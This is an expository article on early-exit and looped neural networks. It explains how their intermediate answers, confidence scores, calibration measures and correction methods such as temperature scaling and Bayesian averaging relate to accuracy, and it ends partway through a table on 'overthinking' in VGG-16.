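# Early-exit and recurrent neural networks that monitor their own uncertainty

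## How early-exit and recurrent networks produce a sequence of answers

Early-exit networks and recurrent-depth networks are two families of neural network that can use more computation on some inputs than on others. An ordinary network puts every input through the same fixed series of steps and produces one answer at the end. Networks in these two families can produce provisional answers at several points along the way, and a stopping rule selects which one to use as the final answer. The purpose is usually to reduce computation on easy questions or to answer hard ones better by computing more. The sequence of provisional answers is a by-product, but it contains information that a single final answer lacks, some of which helps to tell right answers from wrong ones.

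A neural network consists of layers. Each layer is a mathematical function that takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights that training has adjusted, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list at any given point is the network's internal state. At the end, a classifier turns the last state into a score *z* for each possible class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into class probabilities:

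$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The network's answer is the class with the largest result. In a language model, the classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. The results are probabilities only in the sense that they are positive and add up to one. The formula does not ensure that answers with a probability of 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

### Classifiers along a stack of layers

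An early-exit network has classifiers attached to intermediate layers, any of which can give the final answer. An exit is one of these classifiers, or the point where computation stops. Meronen, Trapp and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, write the prediction at exit *k* as softmax(W<sub>k</sub>φ<sub>k</sub> + b<sub>k</sub>), where φ<sub>k</sub> is the internal state that reaches the exit and W<sub>k</sub> and b<sub>k</sub> are weights used only by that exit. The exits share the layers below them, so going from the second exit to the third requires computing only the layers in between and one small classifier.

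There are two ways to train such a network. In joint training, each exit *n* has a loss *L*<sub>n</sub>, a number that grows as the exit's probabilities depart from the correct label, and the training procedure adjusts all the weights together to reduce a weighted sum, Σ *w*<sub>n</sub>*L*<sub>n</sub>. The other way is to freeze the weights of a trained network and train only the new classifiers. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) tried both in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, placing six exits at roughly 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90% of the network's total computation. Freezing leaves the original predictions unchanged but gives weaker exits, because the early layers were trained only to support the last classifier. On a benchmark of small photographs in 200 classes, the best exit reached 50.1% accuracy in a frozen 56-layer network and 54.1% in a jointly trained one. The unmodified network reached 53.9%.

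During inference, the simplest stopping rule compares exit confidence, the highest class probability at an exit, with a threshold. If confidence at the first exit reaches the threshold, the network returns that exit's answer and stops. Otherwise it continues to the next exit and repeats the test. If it reaches the last exit, it returns that exit's answer regardless of confidence. Some designs instead use entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, and stop when it falls below a threshold. Entropy is near zero when one class has almost all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable.

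Here are invented numbers for one photograph of a horse, taken from an odd angle, in a network with four exits and three classes:

| Exit | Dog | Horse | Deer | Answer | Exit confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.20 | dog | 0.42 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | horse | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.10 | horse | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 | horse | 0.94 | 0.27 |

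With a threshold of 0.75, the network stops at exit 3 with the right answer. With a threshold of 0.90, it continues to exit 4 and gives the same answer, a small case of overthinking, which means continuing to compute after a right answer was available. With a threshold of 0.40, it stops at exit 1 and answers "dog". The answer changed between the first two exits, but the entropy at both is the same to two decimals, so neither confidence score reflects the change.

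The design goes back to *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017), which used joint training and the entropy rule. An earlier proposal, Conditional Deep Learning, had added simple classifiers without training them together with the network. The amount of computation BranchyNet saved depended heavily on the task. With a small network for handwritten digits, 94.3% of test images left at the first exit, and the average time per image on an ordinary processor fell from 3.37 to 0.62 milliseconds with no loss of accuracy. With a 110-layer network for small colour photographs, 44.7% of images needed every layer. Speed nearly doubled, but accuracy fell from 80.70% to 79.17%.

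Early exits can also reduce a network's final accuracy. In *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that adding a single intermediate classifier to a standard image network could cut its final accuracy by up to 7%. They suspected that the extra classifier pushes the early layers to learn features that are immediately useful and to lose information that later layers need. The early exits themselves also perform poorly, because early layers lack the coarse, whole-image features that classification needs. Their Multi-Scale DenseNet computes coarse and fine features at every layer and connects each layer to all later ones, so that later layers can bypass features that an early exit has distorted.

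It is unclear how general the harm is. Huang, Chen and colleagues gave the intermediate and final losses equal weight in that test. Kaya and colleagues started the weight of each exit at 0.01, raised it gradually to match the exit's share of the computation, and found that joint training often improved the original accuracy. These results suggest giving early exits less weight, whereas Teerapittayanon and colleagues reported better results at later exits when they gave early ones more weight. The three groups used different networks and data, so the weighting alone may not explain the disagreement.

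### One block of layers, applied repeatedly

A recurrent-depth, or looped, network applies the same block of layers repeatedly to its internal state before answering. Each application is an iteration. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, give a notation that covers the whole family. Slightly simplified, it reads:

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_t = R(s_{t-1}, e), \qquad p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(C(s_t))$$

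The prelude, *P*, is a set of layers that encodes the input *x* once. The repeated block, *R*, turns the previous state and the encoded input into the next state. The coda, *C*, contains the output layers. The network normally applies *C* only after the last iteration, but *C* can produce an answer from any state because the same block produces them all in the same shape. An input's trajectory is the sequence of internal states for that input, together with the answers read from them. A readout is any rule that turns a trajectory into an answer, a confidence score or a decision to stop. Both terms also apply to early-exit networks.

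A numerical example shows why *e* enters again at every iteration. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, use the rule "add one and halve". Starting from 9, it gives 5, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on towards 1. Every other starting number also leads to 1, so if the input served only as the starting number, enough iterations would erase it. If the rule is "add *e* and halve", the state approaches *e*, and the result depends on the input however long the loop runs.

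Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, added looping to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Older recurrent networks process a sentence word by word, whereas the Universal Transformer repeatedly revises the representations of all words at once. A halting mechanism can end the revisions sooner for some words than for others. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, observed that such repetition often changes the state less and less, so they computed the limit directly. Their network uses a root-finding algorithm to solve *s* = *R*(*s*, *e*), which gives the state that endless iteration would reach if it converged. Training depends only on that end state, which reduced memory use by up to 88% in their experiments. It also means that training does not constrain the solver's intermediate states, so there is less reason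 to treat them as provisional answers.

Large looped language models appeared in 2025. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports that when a four-layer language model loops up to twelve times, accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the total depth. In the same month, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues presented Huginn in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and was trained on 800 billion tokens. It has two prelude layers, a repeated block of four and two coda layers, so 32 iterations amount to 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The starting state is random noise. During training, the number of iterations varied at random around a mean of 32, and the loss was applied to the output after the last iteration. Huginn's intermediate states are readable only because this trained the coda to work on states from many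 different depths.

Ouro, introduced by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trains its intermediate states more directly to be readable. It has no prelude or coda and does not re-inject the input; it applies its entire stack of layers up to four times. An output layer produces next-token probabilities after each iteration, and all of these outputs contribute to the loss. Each contribution is weighted by a halting signal, an output trained to indicate whether the network should stop at that point. The two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and matched ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found that as the loop continues, Huginn's state settles while Ouro's keeps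 drifting.

An intermediate state that can be decoded into an answer is not necessarily a step in a chain of reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decoded Huginn's intermediate states on arithmetic problems in two ways, one of them through the coda, and found little evidence of structured intermediate reasoning, though it does not rule it out. The sequence of answers can still help estimate how reliable the final answer is, even if no answer follows logically from the one before.

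In 2026, Huang, Shi and colleagues began to separate the effects of these design choices by training the Huginn and Ouro designs from scratch with 730 million parameters, the same data and the same logical depth. The full Huginn design beat Ouro's on all ten benchmarks. Most of the gain in mathematics came from confining the loop to the middle layers, which raised the score on a set of competition problems from 20.8% to 32.8%. Re-injecting the input then lowered that score to 29.2% but raised the score on a reasoning test with worked examples from 48.3% to 54.9%. Re-injection can therefore lower performance on some tasks, contrary to what the halving rule suggests. However, these models ran only eight iterations, perhaps too few for the input to fade.

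Looping also has drawbacks. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, estimate that a 410-million-parameter model with four iterations performs like an ordinary 580-million-parameter model but takes as much computation to train as a one-billion-parameter model. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that when the model is used, each extra iteration adds a full pass through the block to the waiting time, and standard implementations store a separate set of intermediate results for every pass. A signal that shows when to stop can therefore save time and computation.

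### Four signals in a trajectory

Exit confidence is the first signal, and it rises from 0.42 to 0.94 in the horse example. A looped network also produces a confidence value after each iteration. Agreement is whether successive answers match, as they do from exit 2 onwards. Settling means that the state changes less between iterations as it nears a fixed point, a state that another iteration would leave unchanged. Only looped networks settle in this strict sense, because the layers of an early-exit network have different weights and so do not repeat a single operation. Halting time is the number of iterations or exits used before stopping, which is three for the horse with a threshold of 0.75.

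Each of these signals can serve as a cue, a property of the processing from which an observer or another part of the system infers how reliable an answer is. People use such a cue when they trust a name because it came to mind quickly. Speed is useful here only to the extent that quick recall tends to be correct. Similarly, a network's confidence or halting time is useful only to the extent that it correlates with accuracy, which has to be measured for each signal.

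### Measuring a signal: calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure departures from this ideal they sort *n* predictions into bins by confidence and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin *B*<sub>m</sub>. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bin:

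$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) distinguishes it from calibration, which is how closely confidence values match how often the answers are right. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of right answers that pass a threshold against the share of wrong answers that pass it, for every possible threshold. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) writes it as a count over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, a form that is easy to compute by hand. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking,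 and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the score tends to rank wrong answers above right ones.

Take six invented predictions, three right and three wrong, with three different scores attached to each:

| Prediction | Outcome | Exit confidence | Constant score | Compressed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 2 | right | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
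| 4 | right | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| **ECE** | | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With bins of width 0.2, the exit confidences fall into two groups. Predictions 1 to 3 have an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of two thirds, a gap of 0.233. Predictions 4 to 6 have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of one third, a gap of 0.367. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.233 + 0.5 × 0.367 = 0.30. The three correct and three wrong predictions form 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in every pair except prediction 4 against prediction 3, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

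The constant score is perfectly calibrated because it is always 0.50 and half the answers are right. But it is useless for picking out errors, since it gives the right and wrong answers the same score in all nine pairs. The compressed score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but its average of 0.965 is far above the accuracy of 0.50.

The compressed score is the easier of the two to repair. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) explains that any strictly increasing rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged but can move the probabilities closer to the truth or further from it. With enough labelled examples, one could stretch the compressed score until it matched how often the predictions were correct, but no rescaling can make six equal scores differ. AUROC is only guaranteed to stay the same if all predictions share one rescaling. If each exit of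 a network has its own, the order of predictions from different exits can change, and so can the pooled AUROC.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, chose AUROC because the scores they studied could rank answers well and still be on the wrong scale. When three language models output a confidence score for a single answer, the average AUROC was 0.79 on engineering questions and 0.57 on law.

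### Two sources of uncertainty

Low confidence can have different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when a photograph shows both a dog and a horse but the label names only one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limits on what the network has learned, and more training data can reduce it. Meronen and colleagues associate epistemic uncertainty with hard images that the current stage of the network cannot yet classify, so it can also reflect limited computation. The network is uncertain about the odd-angled horse at exit 1 and much less so at exit 4, without any new data. More layers cannot resolve the uncertainty about the photograph of both animals, because nothing in the image shows which label is correct.

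The class probabilities at a single exit do not distinguish these cases. Either photograph could produce an even split between dog and horse, and a rule that continues whenever confidence is low would use the full computation on both. Ambiguity also does not always produce low confidence. Meronen and colleagues found that their network's confident errors included ambiguous images and some images with clearly wrong labels, where the network's answer was counted as an error only because the label was wrong.

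## Confidence at an exit and how well it matches accuracy

Besides exit confidence and entropy, a stopping rule can use the margin, which is the highest class probability minus the second highest and so measures the lead over the nearest rival. For an image with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the scores are:

$$\text{confidence} = 0.60, \qquad \text{margin} = 0.60 - 0.30 = 0.30$$

$$\text{entropy} = -(0.60\ln 0.60 + 0.30\ln 0.30 + 0.10\ln 0.10) = 0.90$$

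A second image, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, has the same confidence, a margin of 0.40 and an entropy of 0.95. Its prediction is more certain than the first image's by margin, because its second-highest probability is lower, but less certain by entropy, because its remaining probability is spread evenly. With only two classes, all three scores put inputs in the same order of certainty, because if the highest probability is *p*, the margin is 2*p* − 1 and entropy falls steadily as *p* rises above 0.5.

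With more classes, the best score has to be found by experiment. Meronen and colleagues tried entropy and the variance of the prediction as exit criteria on a Multi-Scale DenseNet, and both did worse than the highest probability.

### Why an exit can be confident and wrong

Ordinary training rewards high confidence. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct class. In a two-class task, *p* depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 2 in favour of the correct class gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.127. A gap of 4 gives 0.98 and 0.018, and a gap of 8 gives 0.9997 and 0.0003. So after an exit has learned to classify its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by widening the gaps, and no finite gap minimises it. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (Kallel, Tölle and colleagues, 2026) identifies this growth as a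 source of overconfidence. The larger weights that produce these gaps also apply to new images, so if a new image's features favour the wrong class, the gap is just as wide in the wrong direction.

An early exit also lacks the whole-image features that later layers compute. It may rely mostly on colour, so it could mistake a horse photographed among trees for a deer with similar colours.

Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, found that calibration was worse at the last exit than at the first in networks they trained from scratch. In a large Multi-Scale DenseNet with eight exits, tested on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.062 at the first exit to 0.139 at the last, while accuracy rose from 65% to 75%. In a 12-layer vision transformer on a ten-class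 version of the benchmark, ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.299. Later exits probably fit the training images more closely, which lets the gaps widen further.

A transformer pretrained on a large collection of images showed yet another pattern. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, its early exits were underconfident, and overconfidence appeared only after the ninth of twelve layers. An exit that is underconfident on average can still make confident mistakes on particular images. Mofakhami and colleagues also show a plain photograph of a snake for which the fifth exit of a network with the same backbone passed a threshold of 0.75 with a wrong answer.

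### What a threshold lets through

An input continues to later exits until its confidence crosses the threshold. A wrong answer given with high confidence therefore becomes final before later exits have a chance to correct it. Each further exit an input reaches is also another chance for a wrong answer to cross the threshold.

An exit's average confidence can match its accuracy even when it is overconfident about the images it releases. Suppose an exit receives 100 images. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.95 and classifies 48 of these correctly. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.50 and classifies 28 correctly. Average confidence is 0.77 and accuracy is 76%, so the two nearly match. But a threshold of 0.90 releases only the 60 confident images, and their accuracy is 80%, not 95%. The exit is underconfident about the other 40, which balances the average, but those images stay in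 the network. If confidence matched accuracy at every level, about 95% of the released images would be classified correctly.

In *Beyond Greedy Exits*, Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) attached exits to BERT-large, a 24-layer language model, and tested it on QNLI, a two-class task in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. For each of the first twelve layers, they plotted the probability that the exit gave to the correct class. At the first three layers, most values were near 0.5, so these exits had learned little and their confidence was appropriately low. At the fourth layer, the values rose for most inputs, but about 12% of inputs had a probability above 0.7 on the wrong class. With a threshold of 0.7, all of these would exit with the wrong answer. A stricter threshold would let fewer of them exit, but it would require more computation on the inputs that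 the fourth layer gets right.

The full network answers 92.0% of QNLI questions correctly, so it errs on 8%. If this figure and the fourth-layer figure describe the same examples, the later layers would have corrected at least a third of the fourth layer's confident errors.

Overconfidence also depends on how much data the network was trained on. Meronen and colleagues trained Multi-Scale DenseNets in three sizes on each of three image benchmarks and measured the ECE of the networks' early-exit answers, averaged over a range of computing budgets. ECE was between 0.178 and 0.190 on CIFAR-100 and between 0.16 and 0.18 on Caltech-256. On ImageNet it was only 0.019 for the small network, 0.033 for the medium one and 0.050 for the large one. The ImageNet and Caltech-256 networks were the same apart from the number of outputs, but ImageNet had 1.23 million training images and Caltech-256 had about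 23,000. Meronen and colleagues conclude that the networks were too small to overfit ImageNet but large enough to overfit the other two datasets.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest remedy leaves the network as it is and corrects its probabilities afterwards. Temperature scaling divides every class score by one positive number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

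A temperature *T* above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. To find *T*, one runs the trained network on labelled examples left out of training and picks the value that gives the lowest average loss. In an early-exit network, each exit normally gets its own temperature. Dividing all of an exit's scores by its temperature does not change which score is largest, so the exit's answers stay the same.

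In a two-class task it also keeps the order of the inputs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) derives the confidence after scaling as 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−Δ/*T*</sup>), where Δ is the gap between the two scores. The input with the wider gap has the higher confidence whatever the temperature. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) makes the same point about questions with two options. Here are three invented inputs at one exit:

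| Input | Score gap | Confidence at *T* = 1 | Confidence at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| B | 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| C | 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

With a threshold of 0.85, A and B leave before scaling and only A leaves after it. If the threshold also drops to 0.70, both still leave. Scaling therefore changes which inputs leave only if the threshold stays fixed, which it often does not. A common procedure, which goes back to Huang, Chen and colleagues, sets each exit's threshold so that a chosen share of validation inputs leaves there. Under this procedure, temperature scaling does not change which inputs leave in a two-class task.

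With two classes, temperature scaling can improve calibration at an exit but not discrimination, because AUROC depends only on how inputs rank by confidence, and temperature scaling does not change that ranking. On QNLI, a higher temperature at the fourth layer would lower the confidence of the 12% of inputs that are confidently wrong, but it would lower the confidence of equally confident right answers by the same amount. With a fixed threshold, fewer errors would exit at that layer, but only because fewer inputs would exit there overall.

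With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four classes. Image A has probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and image B has 0.40 for one class and 0.20 for each of the others. A therefore starts with the higher confidence, but at a temperature of 0.3, A's confidence rises to 0.594 and B's to 0.771. B gains more because the lower temperature greatly reduces its three 0.20 probabilities, while A's second-highest probability barely changes.

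How often this happens in practice is less clear. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* argues that it affects a vanishingly small subset of inputs, those whose confidence curves meet exactly at the fitted temperature. That condition is too strict, because two inputs also end up in a different order if their curves cross once anywhere between a temperature of 1 and the fitted one.

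Scaling has only a small measured effect on ranking. Kubaty and colleagues scaled each exit of a Multi-Scale DenseNet on CIFAR-100, which cut the average ECE from 0.21 to 0.02 but raised AUROC only from 0.82 to 0.83. For an early-exit version of EfficientNet on ImageNet, ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.76. These AUROC values compare confidence with the ideal decision to stop rather than with correctness, because they regard calibration as the wrong target for an exit. They set thresholds by the share of inputs leaving, so scaling could help only by changing the order in which confidence ranked the inputs. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 71.38% to 71.92% at a quarter of the full computation and hardly changed at three quarters.

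Meronen and colleagues saw a similar pattern. In their small CIFAR-100 network, temperature scaling alone cut ECE from 0.182 to 0.079, while accuracy fell slightly, from 69.25% to 69.06%. Each exit still gave the same answer for each image, so the loss must have come from images leaving at different exits. On ImageNet, the search for the best temperature returned 1 for every exit, so temperature scaling had no effect.

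### Replacing confidence with measured accuracy

A more direct correction is to look up how often the network was right on inputs with similar confidence. Mofakhami and colleagues sort validation inputs at each exit into 50 bins by confidence and record the accuracy in each bin. The network stops on a new input if the recorded accuracy for its bin reaches the user's target. Some bins hold few examples, so a second version first replaces each example's outcome with the average over its 150 nearest neighbours in confidence.

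With a target of 73% on CIFAR-100, the smoothed lookup reached 73.97% accuracy in the large network, while ordinary confidence thresholding at 0.73 reached 72.72%. The lookup also used more computation, averaging 3.02 exits against 2.43. In the underconfident transformer, confidence thresholding was more accurate and used more computation, running more layers than it needed. Mofakhami and colleagues plotted accuracy against computation for that network and found no noticeable gap between the two methods. Underconfidence therefore mostly wastes computation rather than reducing accuracy as overconfidence does.

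Histogram binning replaces each confidence score with the accuracy of its bin. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) compared several corrections and found that histogram binning gave the best calibration overall but lowered AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions, in most cases. All inputs in a bin receive the same score, so the method loses any information their original ranking gave about which predictions were correct.

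### A Bayesian treatment of the exits

The corrections described so far use only the exit's scores, so two inputs with the same scores receive the same corrected confidence, even if the training set contained many images like the first and none like the second. Meronen and colleagues try to distinguish such inputs by estimating how well the training data determined each exit's weights. Their method starts from a trained network and has four steps.

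1. It treats the layers below each exit as fixed and the exit's trained weights as the most probable values.
2. It measures how steeply the loss rises when those weights change. Where the loss barely rises, the data left the weights poorly determined. A bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights, narrow in the steep directions and wide in the flat ones, represents this uncertainty. The technique is called a Laplace approximation.
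3. For each input, it converts uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about the scores. With **W** for the trained weights and φ for the features that reach the exit (including a constant 1 for the bias), the scores follow a normal distribution:

$$z \sim N\bigl(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\phi,\; (\phi^{\top}\mathbf{V}\phi)\,\mathbf{U}\bigr)$$

4. It draws 50 sets of scores from this distribution, divides each by a temperature, applies the softmax and averages the resulting probabilities.

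**V** and **U** come from the steepness measured in the second step. The factor φ<sup>⊤</sup>**V**φ is a number that grows when an input's features lie in directions that the training data covered poorly, which lets this method reorder inputs even with two classes. Suppose the score gap for one input is 3, which gives a confidence of 0.953, but the gap could equally well be 0, 3 or 6. The confidences for those three gaps are 0.500, 0.953 and 0.998, which average 0.817. A second input with a firmly determined gap of 2.9 keeps its confidence of 0.948 and now ranks above the first.

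The obvious way of drawing samples requires computation that grows with the cube of the number of classes. Meronen and colleagues did most of this work before the network is in use, after which the computation for sampling grows only in proportion to the number of classes. Averaging over draws matters because a single draw adds random noise to the scores that is never averaged away. Mofakhami and colleagues used the Laplace approximation as a comparison, with one draw per input and default settings. On the ten-class benchmark, the small network's accuracy fell from 91.09% to 87.40% as the threshold rose from 0.75 to 0.92.

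Meronen and colleagues combine the Laplace approximation with a second idea: they average the probabilities at each exit with those from all earlier exits.

$$p_k^{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m\,p_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m}$$

The weight *w*<sub>m</sub> is the computation needed to reach exit *m*, so later exits count for more. The averaging adds almost no computation because the network has already made the earlier predictions. In the small CIFAR-100 network, reaching the four exits takes 6.86, 14.35, 26.13 and 38.04 million operations. For the odd-angled horse in the earlier example, the probability of "horse" was 0.38, 0.45, 0.78 and 0.94 at successive exits. With these weights, its confidence at the last exit would be 0.76 instead of 0.94, because the average includes the lower probabilities from the earlier exits.

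Meronen and colleagues applied the parts of the method separately and together to the same trained network, so differences between training runs cannot explain the results. For the small CIFAR-100 network they were:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 69.25 | 0.182 |
| Temperature scaling | 69.06 | 0.079 |
| Laplace approximation with temperature scaling | 69.06 | 0.073 |
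| Averaging over exits | 69.97 | 0.080 |
| Averaging with temperature scaling | 69.99 | 0.028 |
| All three | 69.84 | 0.017 |

Averaging over exits accounts for the gain in accuracy. Most of the gain in calibration comes from combining averaging with temperature scaling, and the Bayesian part reduces ECE only a little further. Its effect is even smaller in the larger networks, where it lowers ECE from 0.028 to 0.026 (medium) and from 0.032 to 0.025 (large).

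On other data, the full method sometimes gave worse calibration than temperature scaling alone or no modification. It raised ECE from 0.019 to 0.052 in the small ImageNet network, which was already well calibrated. On Caltech-256, ECE across the three network sizes was 0.01 to 0.03 with temperature scaling alone and 0.08 to 0.09 with the full method. The full method still improved accuracy over the unmodified network at all three sizes, by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

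The evidence for better discrimination is indirect. On CIFAR-100, Meronen and colleagues used the full method's confidence to choose each image's exit, but took the answer from the unmodified network at that exit. Accuracy improved over the unmodified network, which suggests that the new confidence was a better guide to which images could exit early. They caution that the confidence came from one version of the network and the answers from another, and the two may be right about different images. Their main measures were accuracy, ECE and the log-probability of the correct label, none of which isolates how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

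### Training confidence by reinforcement learning

Instead of correcting an overconfident network afterwards, Kallel and colleagues changed what training rewards. Their classifier, Reinforced Iterative Classification (RIC), is recurrent. An ordinary image network encodes the photograph once. A recurrent module then starts from equal probabilities for all classes and revises them step by step, using the encoded image, its previous probabilities and its internal state. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to increase a reward at each step:

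$$r_t = \ln p_t(y) - \ln p_{t-1}(y)$$

Here *p*<sub>t</sub>(*y*) is the probability of the correct class *y* after step *t*. With ten classes, a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 gives a reward of 1.39, and a further rise to 0.8 adds 0.69. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2 gives a reward of −1.39. The rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the last probability to the first, so without further adjustment only the final answer would matter.

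The adjustment is a discount that makes each reward count 0.8 times as much as the one before. Kallel and colleagues show that this is equivalent to scoring the classifier at a random stopping point, with a 20% chance of stopping after the first step, 16% after the second, 12.8% after the third and so on. The classifier therefore has to produce a usable answer at every step.

Using the same output weights at every step should limit confidence. These weights turn the internal state into probabilities even at early steps, when the states do not yet separate the classes. Larger weights would increase confidence in both later, correct answers and early mistakes. Because the logarithmic loss grows without limit as a mistake becomes more confident, the best weights have a finite size. The proof assumes that the internal states are fixed, but in practice they change along with the weights, so it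 supports the expectation of better calibration without guaranteeing it.

The experiments agree with the prediction. Kallel and colleagues compared RIC with a supervised network that used the same image encoder, on the ten-class photographs, on SVHN (house numbers) and on ImageWoof (dog breeds):

| Benchmark | Supervised accuracy (%) | RIC accuracy (%) | Supervised ECE | RIC ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
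| CIFAR-10 | 92.57 | 93.05 | 0.059 | 0.035 |
| SVHN | 95.80 | 95.86 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| ImageWoof | 82.61 | 85.39 | 0.102 | 0.049 |

Recurrence alone does not explain the improvement. ACT and PonderNet, two supervised methods that learn when to stop, used the same recurrent module, but their ECE was the same as the ordinary supervised network's on the first two benchmarks and 0.097 on ImageWoof. The advantage also grew with the share of wrong training labels, in tests where human annotators had mislabelled 9% and 40% of the images.

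By contrast, RIC's remaining calibration error is mostly slight underconfidence. On ImageWoof, its confidence started low and rose over later steps while ECE fell. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence for a rule that stops at a confidence threshold, but RIC instead stops when a second output, which estimates how much improvement is still to come, falls below zero.

The drawback of RIC is that it trained for 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 300 for the supervised networks. Training the supervised networks for longer would be unlikely to close the gap in calibration, because they became less calibrated as training went on. Stopping them early would help more. On CIFAR-10, the supervised network's lowest ECE was only slightly above RIC's, but it came early in training, whereas RIC reached its lowest ECE when accuracy was already high.

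The main comparison leaves out a supervised network with temperature scaling, the alternative that requires the least computation. Kallel and colleagues say that the two approaches can be combined. The comparison also measures accuracy and ECE but not discrimination, so it does not show why RIC's ECE is lower. RIC's confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones better, or it may only be lower for all answers, as it would be with a higher temperature.

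## Agreement and reversal between successive answers

Two exits can each have well-calibrated confidence and still give different answers to the same input. Neither exit's scores reveal the disagreement, but comparing successive answers does. Here are invented answers from a network with seven exits, the last of which is its final classifier, for five photographs of horses:

| Photograph | Answers at exits 1 to 7 | Changes | Fixed from exit |
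|---|---|---|---|
| A | horse, horse, horse, horse, horse, horse, horse | 0 | 1 |
| B | dog, dog, horse, horse, horse, horse, horse | 1 | 3 |
| C | horse, horse, horse, horse, deer, deer, deer | 1 | 5 |
| D | deer, deer, deer, deer, deer, deer, deer | 0 | 1 |
| E | dog, horse, dog, deer, horse, dog, horse | 6 | 7 |

The answers for A and D are unanimous. The third column counts how often an answer differs from the one before it, and the fourth gives the exit from which the answer stays the same. None of these measures uses probabilities, so overconfidence at an exit does not affect them. They also do not measure whether an answer is right. The answers for B and C each change once, B's from wrong to right and C's from right to wrong, and D's unanimous answer is wrong.

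### Right answers reached early and lost later

Kaya and colleagues studied such changes in 2019 in four kinds of image network, using the six internal exits described earlier. They described overthinking as wasteful when a right answer was available before the last layer, and destructive when the final answer is wrong although an earlier one was right.

Their main example is VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, on Tiny ImageNet, the benchmark of small photographs in 200 classes. They froze the network's weights, so the exits reveal how its original answers developed:

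| Exit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
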